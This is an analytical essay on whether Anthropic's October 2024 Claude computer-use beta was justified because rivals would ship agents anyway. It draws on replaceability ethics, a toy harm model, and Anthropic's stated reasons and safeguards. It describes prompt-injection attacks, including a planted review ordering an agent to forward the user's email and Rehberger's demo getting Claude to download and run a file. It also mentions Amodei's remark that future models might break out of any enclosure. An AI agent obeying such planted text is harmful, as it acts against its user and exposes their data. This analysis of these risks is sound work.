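# The argument that a cautious AI developer should release computer-use agents first because competitors will release them anyway

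## What computer-use agents are and what the argument claims

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating ordinary software as a person would, by clicking and typing. If someone asks it to fill in a form or order groceries, it opens the website or program and works through the steps. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works only inside a web browser. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was the first leading AI developer to offer such a system to the public. On 22 October 2024 it opened a public beta of what it called computer use, announced in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). Below, "the first launch" refers to that beta.

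Two days later, Axios' *Bots venture beyond the text box* (2024) remarked that Anthropic had beaten OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to a product that acts on a user's behalf, even though Anthropic had presented itself as the more safety-conscious of the two. One defence of such a launch, the "anyway" argument, is that if rivals are going to release the same kind of agent anyway, it is better for a developer with safeguards (measures that limit harm, such as blocked sites or a confirmation before each purchase) to go first. Whether the argument works depends largely on when rivals released their agents, what they released, how well they protected it, and whether any of this would have been different had Anthropic waited.

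### How an agent books a table

A user might ask a computer-use agent to book a table for four on Friday at seven. Bookings are a standard use for these systems. Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025) listed reservations among the tasks for Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, and OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) named the booking site OpenTable as a partner.

The agent has two parts. A model decides what to do, and a program around the model handles the computer. They work in a loop:

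1. The user types the request, and the program passes it to the model along with a list of actions the model may call for.
2. The program takes a screenshot and sends the image to the model.
3. The model works out what the screen shows and replies with a command, for example to click at a point 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top, or to type the restaurant's name.
4. The program carries out the command.
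5. The program takes a new screenshot, which might now show a calendar of free tables, and sends it to the model, which chooses the next command.

The loop ends when the model reports in text that it has booked the table, when it needs input from the user, or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the cycle as perception, reasoning and action. Anthropic's 2026 developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, lists 17 actions, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and zooming in on small text. The model can request several actions in one reply.

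The model never acts on the computer directly. When Anthropic first launched computer use, it did not supply a computer. Developers provided the machine, sent screenshots of it to Claude and got commands back, as Simon Willison explained the same day in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024). OpenAI, by contrast, ran Operator's browser itself. The difference matters for safety because whoever runs the machine can block a website or stop the exchange of screenshots and commands.

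According to Willison, earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably give the position of a button in a screenshot, so they could describe a page but not click on it. Anthropic trained Claude to count pixels from the edges of the screen to the target. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that the skill carried over to other software after training on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. The company kept the model off the internet during that training.

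Some agents read a web page's underlying content as well as screenshots. Pichai's *Introducing Gemini 2.0* describes Project Mariner, a prototype Google browser agent that took in both the pixels on the screen and the elements of the page, including its text, code and forms. Anthropic now offers a separate browser tool that works on the page itself. With page text, the model doesn't have to read small print from an image, but screenshots work with nearly any program that a person can see and click.

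### Where harm can enter

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on Operator's risks, tests and safeguards, groups the risks by whether they start with the model, the user or the website. The table booking can go wrong in each of these ways.

The model might choose the wrong Friday or the restaurant's other branch, or accept a cancellation fee that the user never saw. Working from still images can cause further errors. When computer use first launched, Claude pieced the screen together from separate screenshots, and Anthropic warned that it could miss a notification that appeared only briefly. For example, it might miss a message that somebody else had just taken the seven o'clock table if the message appeared and disappeared between two screenshots.

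Small differences in how a request is worded can also affect how often an agent succeeds. OpenAI had its agent search a venue site for a London concert hall, ten times with each of two wordings. It counted three successes with a loosely worded request and eight with a prompt that gave exact hours and pointed the agent to the site's filters.

To get a baseline for such errors, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The sample is small and OpenAI chose the prompts itself, but the result shows why developers put a confirmation step before the final click. Developers have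 to build that step with some care, because a model can request several actions at once. Anthropic tells them to check with the user before each consequential action in a batch, since otherwise the agent may finish a booking before anyone has approved it.

Misuse is a different problem because the agent does what its user wants. Someone could tell it to reserve every free table in town under invented names, to resell the bookings or hurt the restaurants. A person could do this slowly by hand, but an agent makes it quick and easy. Anthropic said computer use might provide a new route for familiar threats such as spam, misinformation and fraud. Asking this user to confirm each booking wouldn't help, but refusals, blocked sites and account monitoring could.

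The third danger is prompt injection, in which an AI system mistakes text planted in a web page, file or message for instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses that the text comes from a third party, neither the user nor the AI. In the booking example, an attacker posts a restaurant review worded as an order to open the user's email and forward the latest messages. The agent takes a screenshot that includes the review, and the model follows the order. The user, who asked for nothing improper, may never notice.

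The attack works because the developer's rules, the user's request and the words on a stranger's website all reach the model as much the same kind of input, and the model has to rank them by how far it should trust each. Developers train models to do this ranking, which OpenAI calls an instruction hierarchy in *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), but training only reduces the failure rate. Simple attacks worked against the first launch. Willison pointed to a demonstration in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger put a line on a web page asking the computer to download and launch a file called Support Tool, and Claude did so.

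Two years on, Anthropic still warns that Claude will sometimes follow commands it finds in content, even against the user's instructions, and advises developers to keep it away from sensitive data. OpenAI describes prompt injection as a long-term problem and compares it to online scams that target people. The damage depends heavily on what the agent can access. An agent logged in to the user's email and bank can do much more harm than one in an empty browser, which can waste the user's time.

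### The premises

A cautious developer can reduce all of these dangers, and a careless one can leave them as they are. The "anyway" argument needs that difference, but it needs several other things too. Set out in full, it goes like this:

1. Rivals will soon ship a comparable agent, whatever the cautious developer does.
2. Going first does not speed them up much.
3. The cautious developer's version does less harm than theirs.
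4. Its example, or its share of the users, makes the overall result safer than if it had waited.

So the cautious developer should launch.

This is a reconstruction of a general defence. In its two launch posts, Anthropic did not cite rivals' plans as a reason for releasing computer use, so the premises should not be read as a record of its thinking.

The claim that rivals will ship regardless is about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing if the developer had not. There was some evidence for it in October 2024, when Axios reported that OpenAI was believed to be working on similar technology. But a company working on an agent is not necessarily about to release it. It may be holding back a prototype, perhaps because of prompt injection, and a competitor's launch may prompt it to release. The premise holds only if the rival's release depends on its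 own readiness and not on what others do.

Acceleration is how much earlier a rival launches because another developer launched first. If a rival would have launched in June but hurries and launches in March, the acceleration is three months. The more eager rivals are, the easier it is to believe both that they would release agents anyway and that they would rush once someone beat them to it. The claim of replaceability is therefore in tension with the claim that acceleration is small, though they can both be true, most clearly when rivals were already moving about as fast as they could.

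Release dates alone may also not show the whole effect. Axios predicted that both Anthropic and OpenAI would find it harder to stay focused on safety as AI development turned into a race. A rival under pressure might keep its planned launch date but drop a month of testing, which would weaken its safeguards.

The argument assumes that the cautious developer's agent does less harm than a competitor's. That may be easy to defend for a consumer product. It is less obvious when the developer sells access to a model and other companies build the agent, because the product people use is then only partly the cautious developer's work. In Anthropic's beta, for example, customers ran the computer and wrote the software around Claude, and Anthropic told them to take their own precautions.

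The argument depends most on its last premise. A safer agent released alongside riskier ones adds its own harm to theirs, so it makes the world safer only if it also reduces the harm they do. It could draw users away from a riskier product, or it could set an example that leads a rival to add a confirmation step before its agent books and pays. If the rival had already planned that step, the example made no difference. In the weeks or months before any rival ships, the alternative to the cautious developer's agent is no comparable agent from a leading developer, so waiting would avoid much of the harm the agent does in that period.

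### Two arguments that are easily confused with it

A related argument holds that release is safer while models are still weak. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for releasing computer use. It judged that introducing the capability was probably better while its models needed only AI Safety Level 2 safeguards, so that problems would surface before the stakes were too high. Level 2 is a lower grade in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to the dangers a model poses. OpenAI has a similar approach, "iterative deployment", in which it releases a product to a limited group, learns from use and then widens access.

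This reasoning compares an early release with a later one by the same company, so it would apply just as well to a company with no rivals. If nobody else were within two years of shipping an agent, the first premise of the "anyway" argument would be false, yet an early release might still be a good way to learn about prompt injection. The "anyway" argument could still hold for a developer that has only a very capable model and a rival that will ship something similar next week, even though it is too late for that developer to release while models are weak.

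The other related argument is that products bring a safety-focused developer the revenue it needs to pay for research and computing power, and the standing in the industry it needs for governments and other companies to listen to it. This could be true even if the launch sped up every rival, since the company might accept that for what the money and standing let it do later. It could also be false even if the launch made agents safer, for example because the company already had all the funding it could use. The argument gives little reason to release computer-use agents in particular, because any profitable product would serve.

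The word "influence" causes some of the confusion. The "anyway" argument depends on influence such as rivals copying a safeguard because they saw it in Anthropic's product. When a minister takes Anthropic's call because the company is large, that influence belongs to the argument about revenue and standing. A defender of the first launch can hold all three positions, but evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

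### The launches that followed

Rivals' release dates are most directly relevant to the "anyway" argument. MobileSyrup's *Google globally launches enhanced Gemini 2.0 Flash model* gives the date of the Mariner announcement, OpenAI gave the date of its own release, and Luu (2025) gives the date for Manus in *New Chinese AI agent Manus sparks industry buzz*. Day counts start from 22 October 2024.

- 11 December 2024, 50 days: Google announces Project Mariner and opens it to trusted testers.
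- 23 January 2025, 93 days: OpenAI releases Operator to subscribers of its Pro plan in the United States.
- 6 March 2025, 135 days: the start-up Butterfly Effect launches Manus, a general-purpose agent, by invitation.

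## When "someone else would do it" justifies an act

Anthropic may have changed little by going first, since Project Mariner, Operator and Manus all appeared within five months of its launch. Even if so, that may not excuse a release that did some harm. Philosophers have disagreed about this kind of excuse for half a century, mostly with weapons research, oil companies or pollution in mind. Much of what they say also applies to software. One large exception is that launching a product doesn't stop competitors from launching their own, whereas taking a job keeps someone else from having it.

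### The weapons scientist

In 1975 the British philosopher Jonathan Glover published "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". One of his main examples is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover points out that this defence would excuse almost anyone who worked as a hired killer or a torturer, because somebody else is always willing to take such a job.

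Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, still find the excuse hard to answer. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) tests an act by comparing the actual history of the world with how it would have gone had the person acted differently. If another scientist would have made the same weapons, the two histories look much alike.

Glover keeps the consequentialist test but replies that the scientist has not counted all the results. If the scientist refuses the weapons job, he can look for useful research instead, while the person who takes it might not have done anything useful otherwise. Refusing on principle may also slightly change what his colleagues think of such work. He can campaign against it too, which would look hypocritical if he worked in the laboratory. He could instead take the job and work as slowly as possible, but that would require constant deception, which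 Glover doubts people can confine to one part of their lives.

These side effects don't always favour refusal. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, for whom the balance might favour taking the job. He contrasts most people, whose refusal few would notice, with someone like Bertrand Russell, whose refusal could matter a great deal. A leading AI developer is closer to Russell, because other companies and governments notice what it releases. Once it has an agent on the market, it will also find it harder to persuade anyone else to hold one back.

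Some people would refuse the job whatever the results. Glover calls their view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's Nobel lecture, which said that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. He objects that others may suffer because the refuser wants to avoid taking part in wrongdoing, and that the principle relies on a disputed belief that doing harm is worse than letting it happen. He can admire the character of people who live by it and still think they sometimes choose wrongly.

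The best-known example of this view comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, who opposes chemical weapons, can get a job making them, and if he declines, a far more zealous chemist will take it. A cautious developer with careless rivals is in a similar position. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), William MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George, but argues that integrity gives no reason to refuse if the person has no deep commitment against the work, or if the commitment rests on a mistake about what the work will do. He cites Friedrich Engels, who took a job he hated in a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research and, in MacAskill's view, showed more integrity by doing so. A company committed to AI safety could likewise see a risky launch as betraying its purpose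 or serving it. Which view is right depends partly on how the launch affects rivals, so a company that appeals to integrity still needs to find out what that effect would be.

### Why a launch is not like a job

MacAskill's account of replaceability is the closest thing in this literature to a defence of the "anyway" argument. He starts with a doctor, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week working for a charity. If she turned the job down, a slightly less able doctor would take it and save nine, so Sophie saves only one additional life a week by accepting.

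The same subtraction applies to harmful work. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company so she can give away much of her salary. Someone else would have taken the job, so she makes nobody worse off if her work leads to no more carbon dioxide than theirs would have. If it leads to less, she makes people better off. MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

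MacAskill attaches conditions to this argument. A person may do less harm overall than a replacement would but harm different people, as when a wheat speculator makes different trades from the trader who would otherwise have had the job. MacAskill thinks this can be acceptable if the harm is an unintended side effect. If the trader does at least as much harm as the replacement would, he requires a benefit that clearly outweighs the harm, and he doubts that it would be right to cause the deaths of 100 civilians to save 101. He also excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as child trafficking.

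This reasoning can make a harmful job look more innocent than it is. A post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog suggested that MacAskill did not count harm as a further reason to choose a harmless career because of his commitment to replaceability. It quoted a Wall Street veteran's claim that people in mortgage securitisation could not undo the damage even by giving away everything they had ever earned. That claim is about an entire industry, so it doesn't show what one trader's refusal would have achieved. But 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that had promoted the replaceability argument, later listed ignoring direct harm among the ways people misuse it.

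The greater difficulty for the "anyway" argument is that only one person can hold a given job. If Sophie takes the engineering post, the less scrupulous engineer can't, and while Schindler ran his factories, nobody else was running them more harshly. Anthropic's release did not displace OpenAI or Google, which could release their own agents whether or not Anthropic had. A closer comparison would be a company that opens a cleaner refinery beside a dirty one that keeps running.

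Even with jobs, the simple subtraction leaves out the chain of further replacements that one replacement sets off. Benjamin Todd's *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) calls this subtraction the Simple Analysis and criticises it for that omission. If Sophie takes the engineering post, the engineer she displaced goes to another company and displaces someone there, who moves on in turn. Todd's Sophisticated Analysis counts the effects of every step. A product launch can also have a chain of effects, though a less orderly one. A company that has lost the chance to be first might rush out its own agent, or delay it to add something new, and a third company might then react.

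There may also be no replacement at all. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours put less weight on replaceability than it once had, partly because a skilled job that one person turns down often stays empty for lack of a suitable substitute. The announcement of Mariner 50 days later suggests that computer use in 2024 did have a substitute developer, at least for a prototype, even though it takes an unusually capable model to find the right button in a screenshot.

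### When every developer can say it

Five developers might all prefer to keep agents off the market for another year. If each expects the other four to launch and concludes that waiting would achieve nothing, all five will launch. Their predictions will be correct, but only because each of them accepted the argument that the others would release anyway.

Glover doesn't think it helps to give the usual response, "what if everyone did that?" Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the answer depends on how one describes the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be alarming. But the scientist's actual situation is that an equally qualified person will take the job if he refuses, and if everyone in that situation took the job, the result would be much the same as if they had refused. If people were forbidden to take others' behaviour into account,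 the test would be dangerous to follow. A state facing armed enemies might disarm because universal disarmament would be good, and be destroyed because no other state did. A developer that is right about its rivals therefore has an answer to "what if everyone did that?" The five developers need a way to change one another's plans, such as an agreement to wait.

Kagan considers a related problem, in which many people together cause harm but no one person's contribution seems to matter. In one example, thousands of factories release a toxin, and the wind spreads it so thinly that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. One molecule doesn't affect anyone's health, but thousands together make people ill. He sees the same problem in buying factory-farmed chicken, since no single purchase seems to affect how many birds the store orders.

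Kagan believes that these descriptions are misleading and that the individual acts do make a difference. If the store orders chickens by the crate, some purchase will trigger the order for another crate, and a shopper who can't tell which purchase that is has to allow for a small chance of a large effect. A launch could work the same way. It might not change most rivals' schedules but still have some chance of leading one company's management to release a prototype it had been holding back.

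An effect can also be real but too small to notice. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits take lunch from 100 villagers. Feeling guilty, the bandits return the next week and each take a single bean from every villager's plate of 100. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers all go hungry again. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each act counts for its fraction of the total. He calls this the principle of divisibility. Kagan rejects a more general rule that assigns every member of a group an equal share of the group's harm, because that share may have no connection with what the member's act changed. His warning seems right for AI launches. It would be a mistake to blame Anthropic for a quarter of the harm from agents merely because it was one of four companies selling them.

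Glover also describes "spirals", in which the number of people doing something affects how many more will do it. When some people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and others sell too. Competition between AI developers might work this way, in which case a launch that sped each rival up by only a week or two could matter more than it seemed to. But Glover admits that it is often impossible to say where a spiral begins or how fast it will go, so the possibility of one is a reason to look for acceleration, not evidence that any took place.

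Julia Nefsky, who published a reply to Kagan in 2011, raises a different concern using a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man about a drop, too little for him to feel. Some philosophers say that people should add their pints anyway, because it is only fair or because they would be taking part in a good project. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky argues that these reasons aren't enough on their own, because if the pint really is useless to the men, it is hard to see why pouring it in counts as doing one's part.

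Her own view is that an act can help bring about a result without making the difference between one result and another, and she defends the need for this kind of answer in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023). On this view, a developer that holds back might help to establish a norm even if its decision changes no rival's plans, but there has to be some way for its restraint to help. The same goes for a developer that launches to set an example. If no rival ever learns of its safeguards or has any reason to copy them, the example is useless.

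### How much people discount credit and blame

An agent's responsibility for an act is separate from the act's effect on the world. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* illustrates this with a group of young men who come across an old man walking alone. One of them is set on robbing him and won't be talked out of it. If another robs him instead, the old man loses the same money, but few would call that robber blameless.

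In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) measured how much being replaceable affects people's judgments of responsibility. They described a village where building a ship takes a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor. Participants saw who had helped build a ship and how many others in each trade could have stepped in, then rated each helper's responsibility from 0 to 100. Each of the three experiments had 100 participants, half of whom judged gears in a machine instead of craftspeople.

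To predict the ratings, Wu and Gerstenberg calculated the chance that at least one replacement would have been available:

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the chance that the first possible replacement would have said yes, p₂ is the chance for the second, and so on up to pₙ. If three carpenters would each have agreed with a probability of 0.75, the replaceability is 0.98. If the probability is 0.25 each, the replaceability falls to 0.58.

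In the first experiment, people assigned less responsibility to helpers who had more possible replacements, with the largest drop between none and one. In the second, Wu and Gerstenberg also varied how busy the replacements were. A craftsperson with four readily available replacements received an average responsibility rating of 63.3, compared with 69.5 for one whose four replacements were all busy. The third experiment varied how available the actual helper had been, and replacements still reduced the responsibility people assigned. A sizeable minority of participants in each experiment seemed to ignore replacements and consider only what each helper had done.

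The ship always got built, so the experiments measured credit for a good result. Wu and Gerstenberg predict that blame works the same way, and cite an earlier experiment by Falk and Szech in which more people agreed to have a mouse killed for money when trading in a market than when deciding alone. If the prediction is right, a company that says its rivals would have shipped anyway can expect somewhat less blame, but still some. It should also expect less credit for a safeguard that rivals would have added without its example. This research describes how people assign credit and blame, which may differ from how they should.

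The formula is also useful for thinking about rivals. If three companies each have a 50% chance of releasing an agent within a year, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. However, this assumes that they decide independently. If all three are waiting for someone else to go first, the true chance could be much lower.

### A simple model

Whether launching reduces harm depends on several quantities, which a formula can combine. Harm is measured in arbitrary units per month.

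- H is the number of months considered.
- T is the number of months until rivals would launch unprompted.
- d is the acceleration, in months.
- r is the monthly harm if the whole market used the rivals' product, and g is the monthly harm if it all used the cautious one.
- a is the cautious developer's share of the market once rivals arrive.
- q is the fraction by which its example reduces the harm that rivals' products do.

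If the cautious developer stays out, there is no harm until rivals launch, and then their product does all of it:

harm without the launch = r(H − T)

If it launches, its own product has the market to itself for T − d months and shares it after that:

harm with the launch = g(T − d) + [a·g + (1 − a)·r·(1 − q)](H − T + d)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the period is H = 24 months and rivals are due to launch after T = 6 months. The rivals' product would do r = 10 units of harm a month and the cautious developer's product g = 6. The cautious developer would end up with 30% of the market (a = 0.3).

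| What the cautious developer does | d | q | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | – | – | 180 |
| Launches, with no effect on rivals | 0 | 0 | 194.4 |
| Launches, and its example cuts rivals' harm by a fifth | 0 | 0.2 | 169.2 |
| Launches, and rivals arrive 3 months sooner but do a tenth less harm | 3 | 0.1 | 188.1 |

In the second row, rivals are certain to release agents, the launch doesn't speed them up, and the cautious product is 40% less harmful than theirs. Launching first still increases total harm, so the certainty that rivals will follow doesn't by itself justify it. The launch adds 36 units of harm in the first six months, when there would otherwise have been no agents, and prevents only 21.6 over the next eighteen months by drawing users away from the riskier product.

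Fairly small changes reverse the result. If launching has no effect on rivals, it breaks even when they are due in 4 months instead of 6, or when the cautious developer ends up with half the market instead of 30%. With the original timing and share, it breaks even when the developer's example cuts rivals' harm by about 11%. Acceleration matters less than one might expect. With q at zero, each month of acceleration adds 2.8 units of harm, because it replaces a month in which the cautious product alone does 6 units with one in which the mixed market does 8.8.

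The model also shows why launch dates can't settle whether launching first was the better choice. OpenAI released Operator about three months after the first launch, but an observer sees only T − d, the gap that remains after any acceleration. With the invented numbers and q at zero, a three-month gap means total harm of 202.8. If rivals were always going to launch then, staying out would have led to total harm of 210, so launching was better. If they had planned to launch after six months and sped up in response, staying out would have led to total harm of 180, so launching was worse.

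The cautious developer could also get its agent ready and launch on the same day as its rivals, an option the "anyway" argument tends to leave out. If it still won 30% of the market, total harm would be 158.4, lower than in any row of the table. In the example, going first would beat this only if the head start cut rivals' harm by about 29% or won the developer 80% of the market. However, a company may not know its rivals' launch dates well enough to match them, and a late entrant might get a smaller share.

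The model leaves out the benefits to users. Someone who can't easily use a mouse may gain a great deal from an agent that does the clicking, and waiting delays that benefit. If the benefits outweigh the harm from the start, the developer has a reason to launch that doesn't depend on its rivals. The model also leaves out what the developer learns from early use, which could make its later products safer, and rivals' products too if it publishes its findings.

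In the model, the whole market also uses the cautious product from the first day, but in practice an early release may have few users. If the market were only a third of its later size for the first six months, the harm in that period would fall from 36 units to 12. A launch that didn't affect rivals would then cause 170.4 units of harm in total, less than staying out. A small beta is therefore easier to defend than a mass release, provided it doesn't lead rivals to rush.

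### Four checks for each case

No one can measure T, d or q directly for the agents that followed the first launch, but asking the same questions of each rival may provide evidence about these quantities.

1. Was the rival already building the product? Prototypes and press reports from before October 2024 would suggest that it would have launched before long in any case. They are weaker evidence about the month.
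2. Did it ship sooner because of the first launch? The best evidence would be a changed schedule or an account from someone involved in the decision. A short gap between two launches is compatible with a great deal of acceleration or none.
3. Did its safeguards follow the first launch's? A resemblance is not enough, since the rival may have planned the same measures already.
4. Was it built on the first developer's product? If a company made its agent out of Anthropic's model, Anthropic supplied part of what it was supposedly powerless to prevent. The claim that the agent would have appeared anyway then depends on whether another model could have done the job at the time.

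## Claude computer use, October 2024: what Anthropic said and shipped

Anthropic released computer use to software developers first. From 22 October 2024, they could try it through Claude's API, which lets other programs send requests to the model, or through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. There was no consumer version. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, told Reuters that an internal team was still exploring one, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic releases AI to automate mouse clicks for coders* (2024).

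### What developers got

Customers had to supply the computer, so Anthropic published a demonstration program. One command set up a small Linux desktop inside a container, a walled-off environment on the developer's machine. Willison got Claude to search a website, compile programs and install missing software, but it failed at Sudoku. Six companies were already trying the feature by launch day, including the coding company Replit, which was using it to check apps while they were being built.

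The agent was slow and fairly expensive to run. Axios reported that a 15-minute business-research task had cost one user $4. Anthropic warned that Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. While the company was recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. Another time it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

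Anthropic measured Claude's computer use with OSWorld, a benchmark of real tasks in desktop software. Each task starts from a prepared computer, and a script checks the result. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks using only screenshots and at most 15 steps per task. The next-best system of the same kind scored 7.7% according to the company's research post, or 7.8% according to its launch announcement. People complete 70 to 75%. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* breaks the score down by type of task and reports a second run, with a better prompt and up to 50 steps.

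| Type of task | Claude, 15 steps | Claude, 50 steps | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 54.2% | 41.7% | 75.0% |
| Office programs | 7.7% | 17.9% | 71.8% |
| Everyday programs | 16.7% | 24.4% | 70.5% |
| Professional programs | 24.5% | 40.8% | 73.5% |
| Several programs together | 7.9% | 10.9% | 73.3% |
| All tasks | 14.9% | 22.0% | 72.4% |

The extra steps helped most in office and professional programs. The apparent drop on operating-system tasks may well be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 34% to 74%.

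A low average score offers limited protection. An agent that usually fails at long spreadsheet jobs may still manage the one simple action an attacker wants, and Claude scored highest on operating-system tasks.

Restricted access and high cost probably limited harm in the months before rivals arrived, but they did little to stop the release from speeding up rivals' work. Rivals could study the feature from the first day. Anthropic had published its demonstration code and the instructions it gave Claude for using the mouse and keyboard, and had revealed that training on a few simple programs was enough. This could have saved a rival some time, though a company already close to a working agent would have gained little.

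### Why Anthropic said it was releasing early

Anthropic gave its fullest explanation in *Developing a computer use model*, the research post that accompanied the launch. It argued that computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply its existing skills and adds little to them. The company was therefore more worried about present-day harms than about catastrophes. Future models might need Level 3 or 4 safeguards because they posed catastrophic risks, and computer use could make those risks worse. Anthropic concluded that it was "likely better to introduce computer use now", while its models needed only Level 2 safeguards.

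Before the launch, Anthropic checked computer use against the three dangers in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It judged that the ability to click was unlikely to add much extreme risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons unless the model also had the necessary knowledge. It accepted that a novice hacker might now be able to run attack scripts through a graphical interface, but thought that anyone who needed this much help probably lacked the knowledge to be an extreme threat. The third danger was that a model might act on its own in harmful ways. Anthropic was already testing for this by measuring how well its models wrote software, and it did not think that using a screen was an important step towards that skill.

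The American and British AI safety institutes and METR, an independent evaluator, tested the model before its release. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in the public database AI Agent Index, these testers reported results but did not say whether the model was safe or ready for release. The judgment that the stakes were low was therefore Anthropic's. Sherwood News' *Anthropic's new Claude AI can control your computer* called Level 2 a "self-assigned grade" and described the company as defending its decision to release the tool before fully understanding how people could misuse it.

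Anthropic compared launching computer use in October 2024 with adding it later to a more dangerous model, but left out the option of continuing to test with a small group of customers. Six companies were already using the feature, and they might have found many of the same problems. A public beta has the advantage of attracting far more people who will try to break the system, including some Anthropic would never have thought to invite, but it also exposes users to more risk.

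The argument also assumes that lessons from a weak model will still apply to a strong one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a reason to doubt this in a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said developers could put guardrails around the current model, for example by preventing it from moving files off a computer. But he thought such precautions would make no sense at Level 4, when a model might be clever enough to break out of any enclosure. Anthropic's lessons about fraud and prompt injection could still be useful in the years before that.

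Those years might not leave much time to learn. In the same interview, Amodei guessed that models would use computers very reliably within a year, and set a target of 80 or 90%. His forecast was somewhat optimistic. In February 2026, almost 16 months after the launch, Anthropic said its new Claude Sonnet 4.6 still lagged behind the most skilled humans but called the rate of progress remarkable, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says New AI Model Is Better at Using Computers* (2026).

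### What its leaders said about rivals

Anthropic did not say that it was launching computer use because others would. It mentioned competitors in its launch posts only in benchmark comparisons. It did advertise Claude as the first frontier model to offer computer use in public beta, so it evidently saw some value in being first.

Its leaders gave other reasons in interviews. Krieger told Reuters that the company wanted feedback from business customers to decide where to focus development. He told Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times* that people would come to trust these agents gradually, as with self-driving cars, starting with a repeated task on a virtual machine with limited access. He also said part of Anthropic's mission was to be "a helpful guide to the future of AI". This could mean setting an example for other companies, but he was talking about Anthropic's products and didn't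 mention rivals.

Anthropic said in a statement quoted in Windows Central's *Anthropic's upgraded Claude AI model outperforms OpenAI-o1 in coding* that it was far better to give computers to "today's more limited, relatively safer models". Its research post had said only "likely better". Amodei made much the same argument to Fridman, saying that it was important to get these capabilities out and that releasing them while they were still limited helped the company learn to prevent abuse.

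Amodei did discuss competitors elsewhere in the interview. His general case for Anthropic's existence is that other companies copy good practices, and his example was the Responsible Scaling Policy. He also said that it doesn't help if three out of five companies are safe when the other two aren't. He was arguing for regulation, but the remark is awkward for the "anyway" argument because it implies that a good example may not be enough to change the companies that matter most.

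The argument that Anthropic should release computer use first because competitors would release it anyway comes mainly from commentators, who usually made only part of it, and from Anthropic's general case for its own existence. A developer who posts as Nearcyan guessed that Anthropic released the feature for a mix of competitive, financial and testing reasons. That guess concerns only motives, and launching early to beat competitors doesn't necessarily make anyone safer.

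Anthropic could have cited some evidence that someone else would eventually have built a computer-use agent. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Controls Computers* reported that several companies were racing to build models that could operate desktop applications. Microsoft researchers had just released OmniParser, a tool that finds the buttons and windows in a screenshot, and in July Amazon had hired leaders and staff from Adept, a start-up that trained models to use software. This is much weaker evidence of when a leading developer would have offered such an agent to the public.

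A company that presents itself as cautious has good reason not to say that it hurried because of a competitor, so rivals may have influenced the release date even though nobody said so. But Anthropic's stated case for the release doesn't depend on what rivals were doing.

### Which safeguards were built in

Anthropic took some precautions itself and recommended others to its customers.

| Measure | Who had to carry it out |
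|---|---|
| Keeping the model off the internet during training | Anthropic |
| Training the model to recognise and resist prompt injection | Anthropic |
| Classifiers (programs that detect computer use and signs of harm) | Anthropic |
| Monitoring requests related to elections | Anthropic |
| Steering Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites | Anthropic |
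| Running the agent on a separate virtual machine | Developer |
| Keeping it away from sensitive data | Developer |
| Limiting it to the websites a task requires | Developer |
| Having a person oversee sensitive tasks | Developer |

Keeping Claude offline during training protected the outside world from a model that, as Amodei explained, might change its behaviour while its actions were having real effects. The precaution did not protect users of the beta, in which the agent could go online, as Sherwood News pointed out.

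Anthropic introduced the election measures because Americans were due to vote two weeks later. It monitored election-related requests even though it did not think computer use was advanced enough to add to existing risks. Anthropic had also looked for ways to abuse the feature and identified mass account creation, mass distribution of content, evasion of age checks and abusive form-filling, none of which it considered an imminent risk. The limits on creating accounts and posting content directly addressed the first two, though Anthropic said it might lift the limits later.

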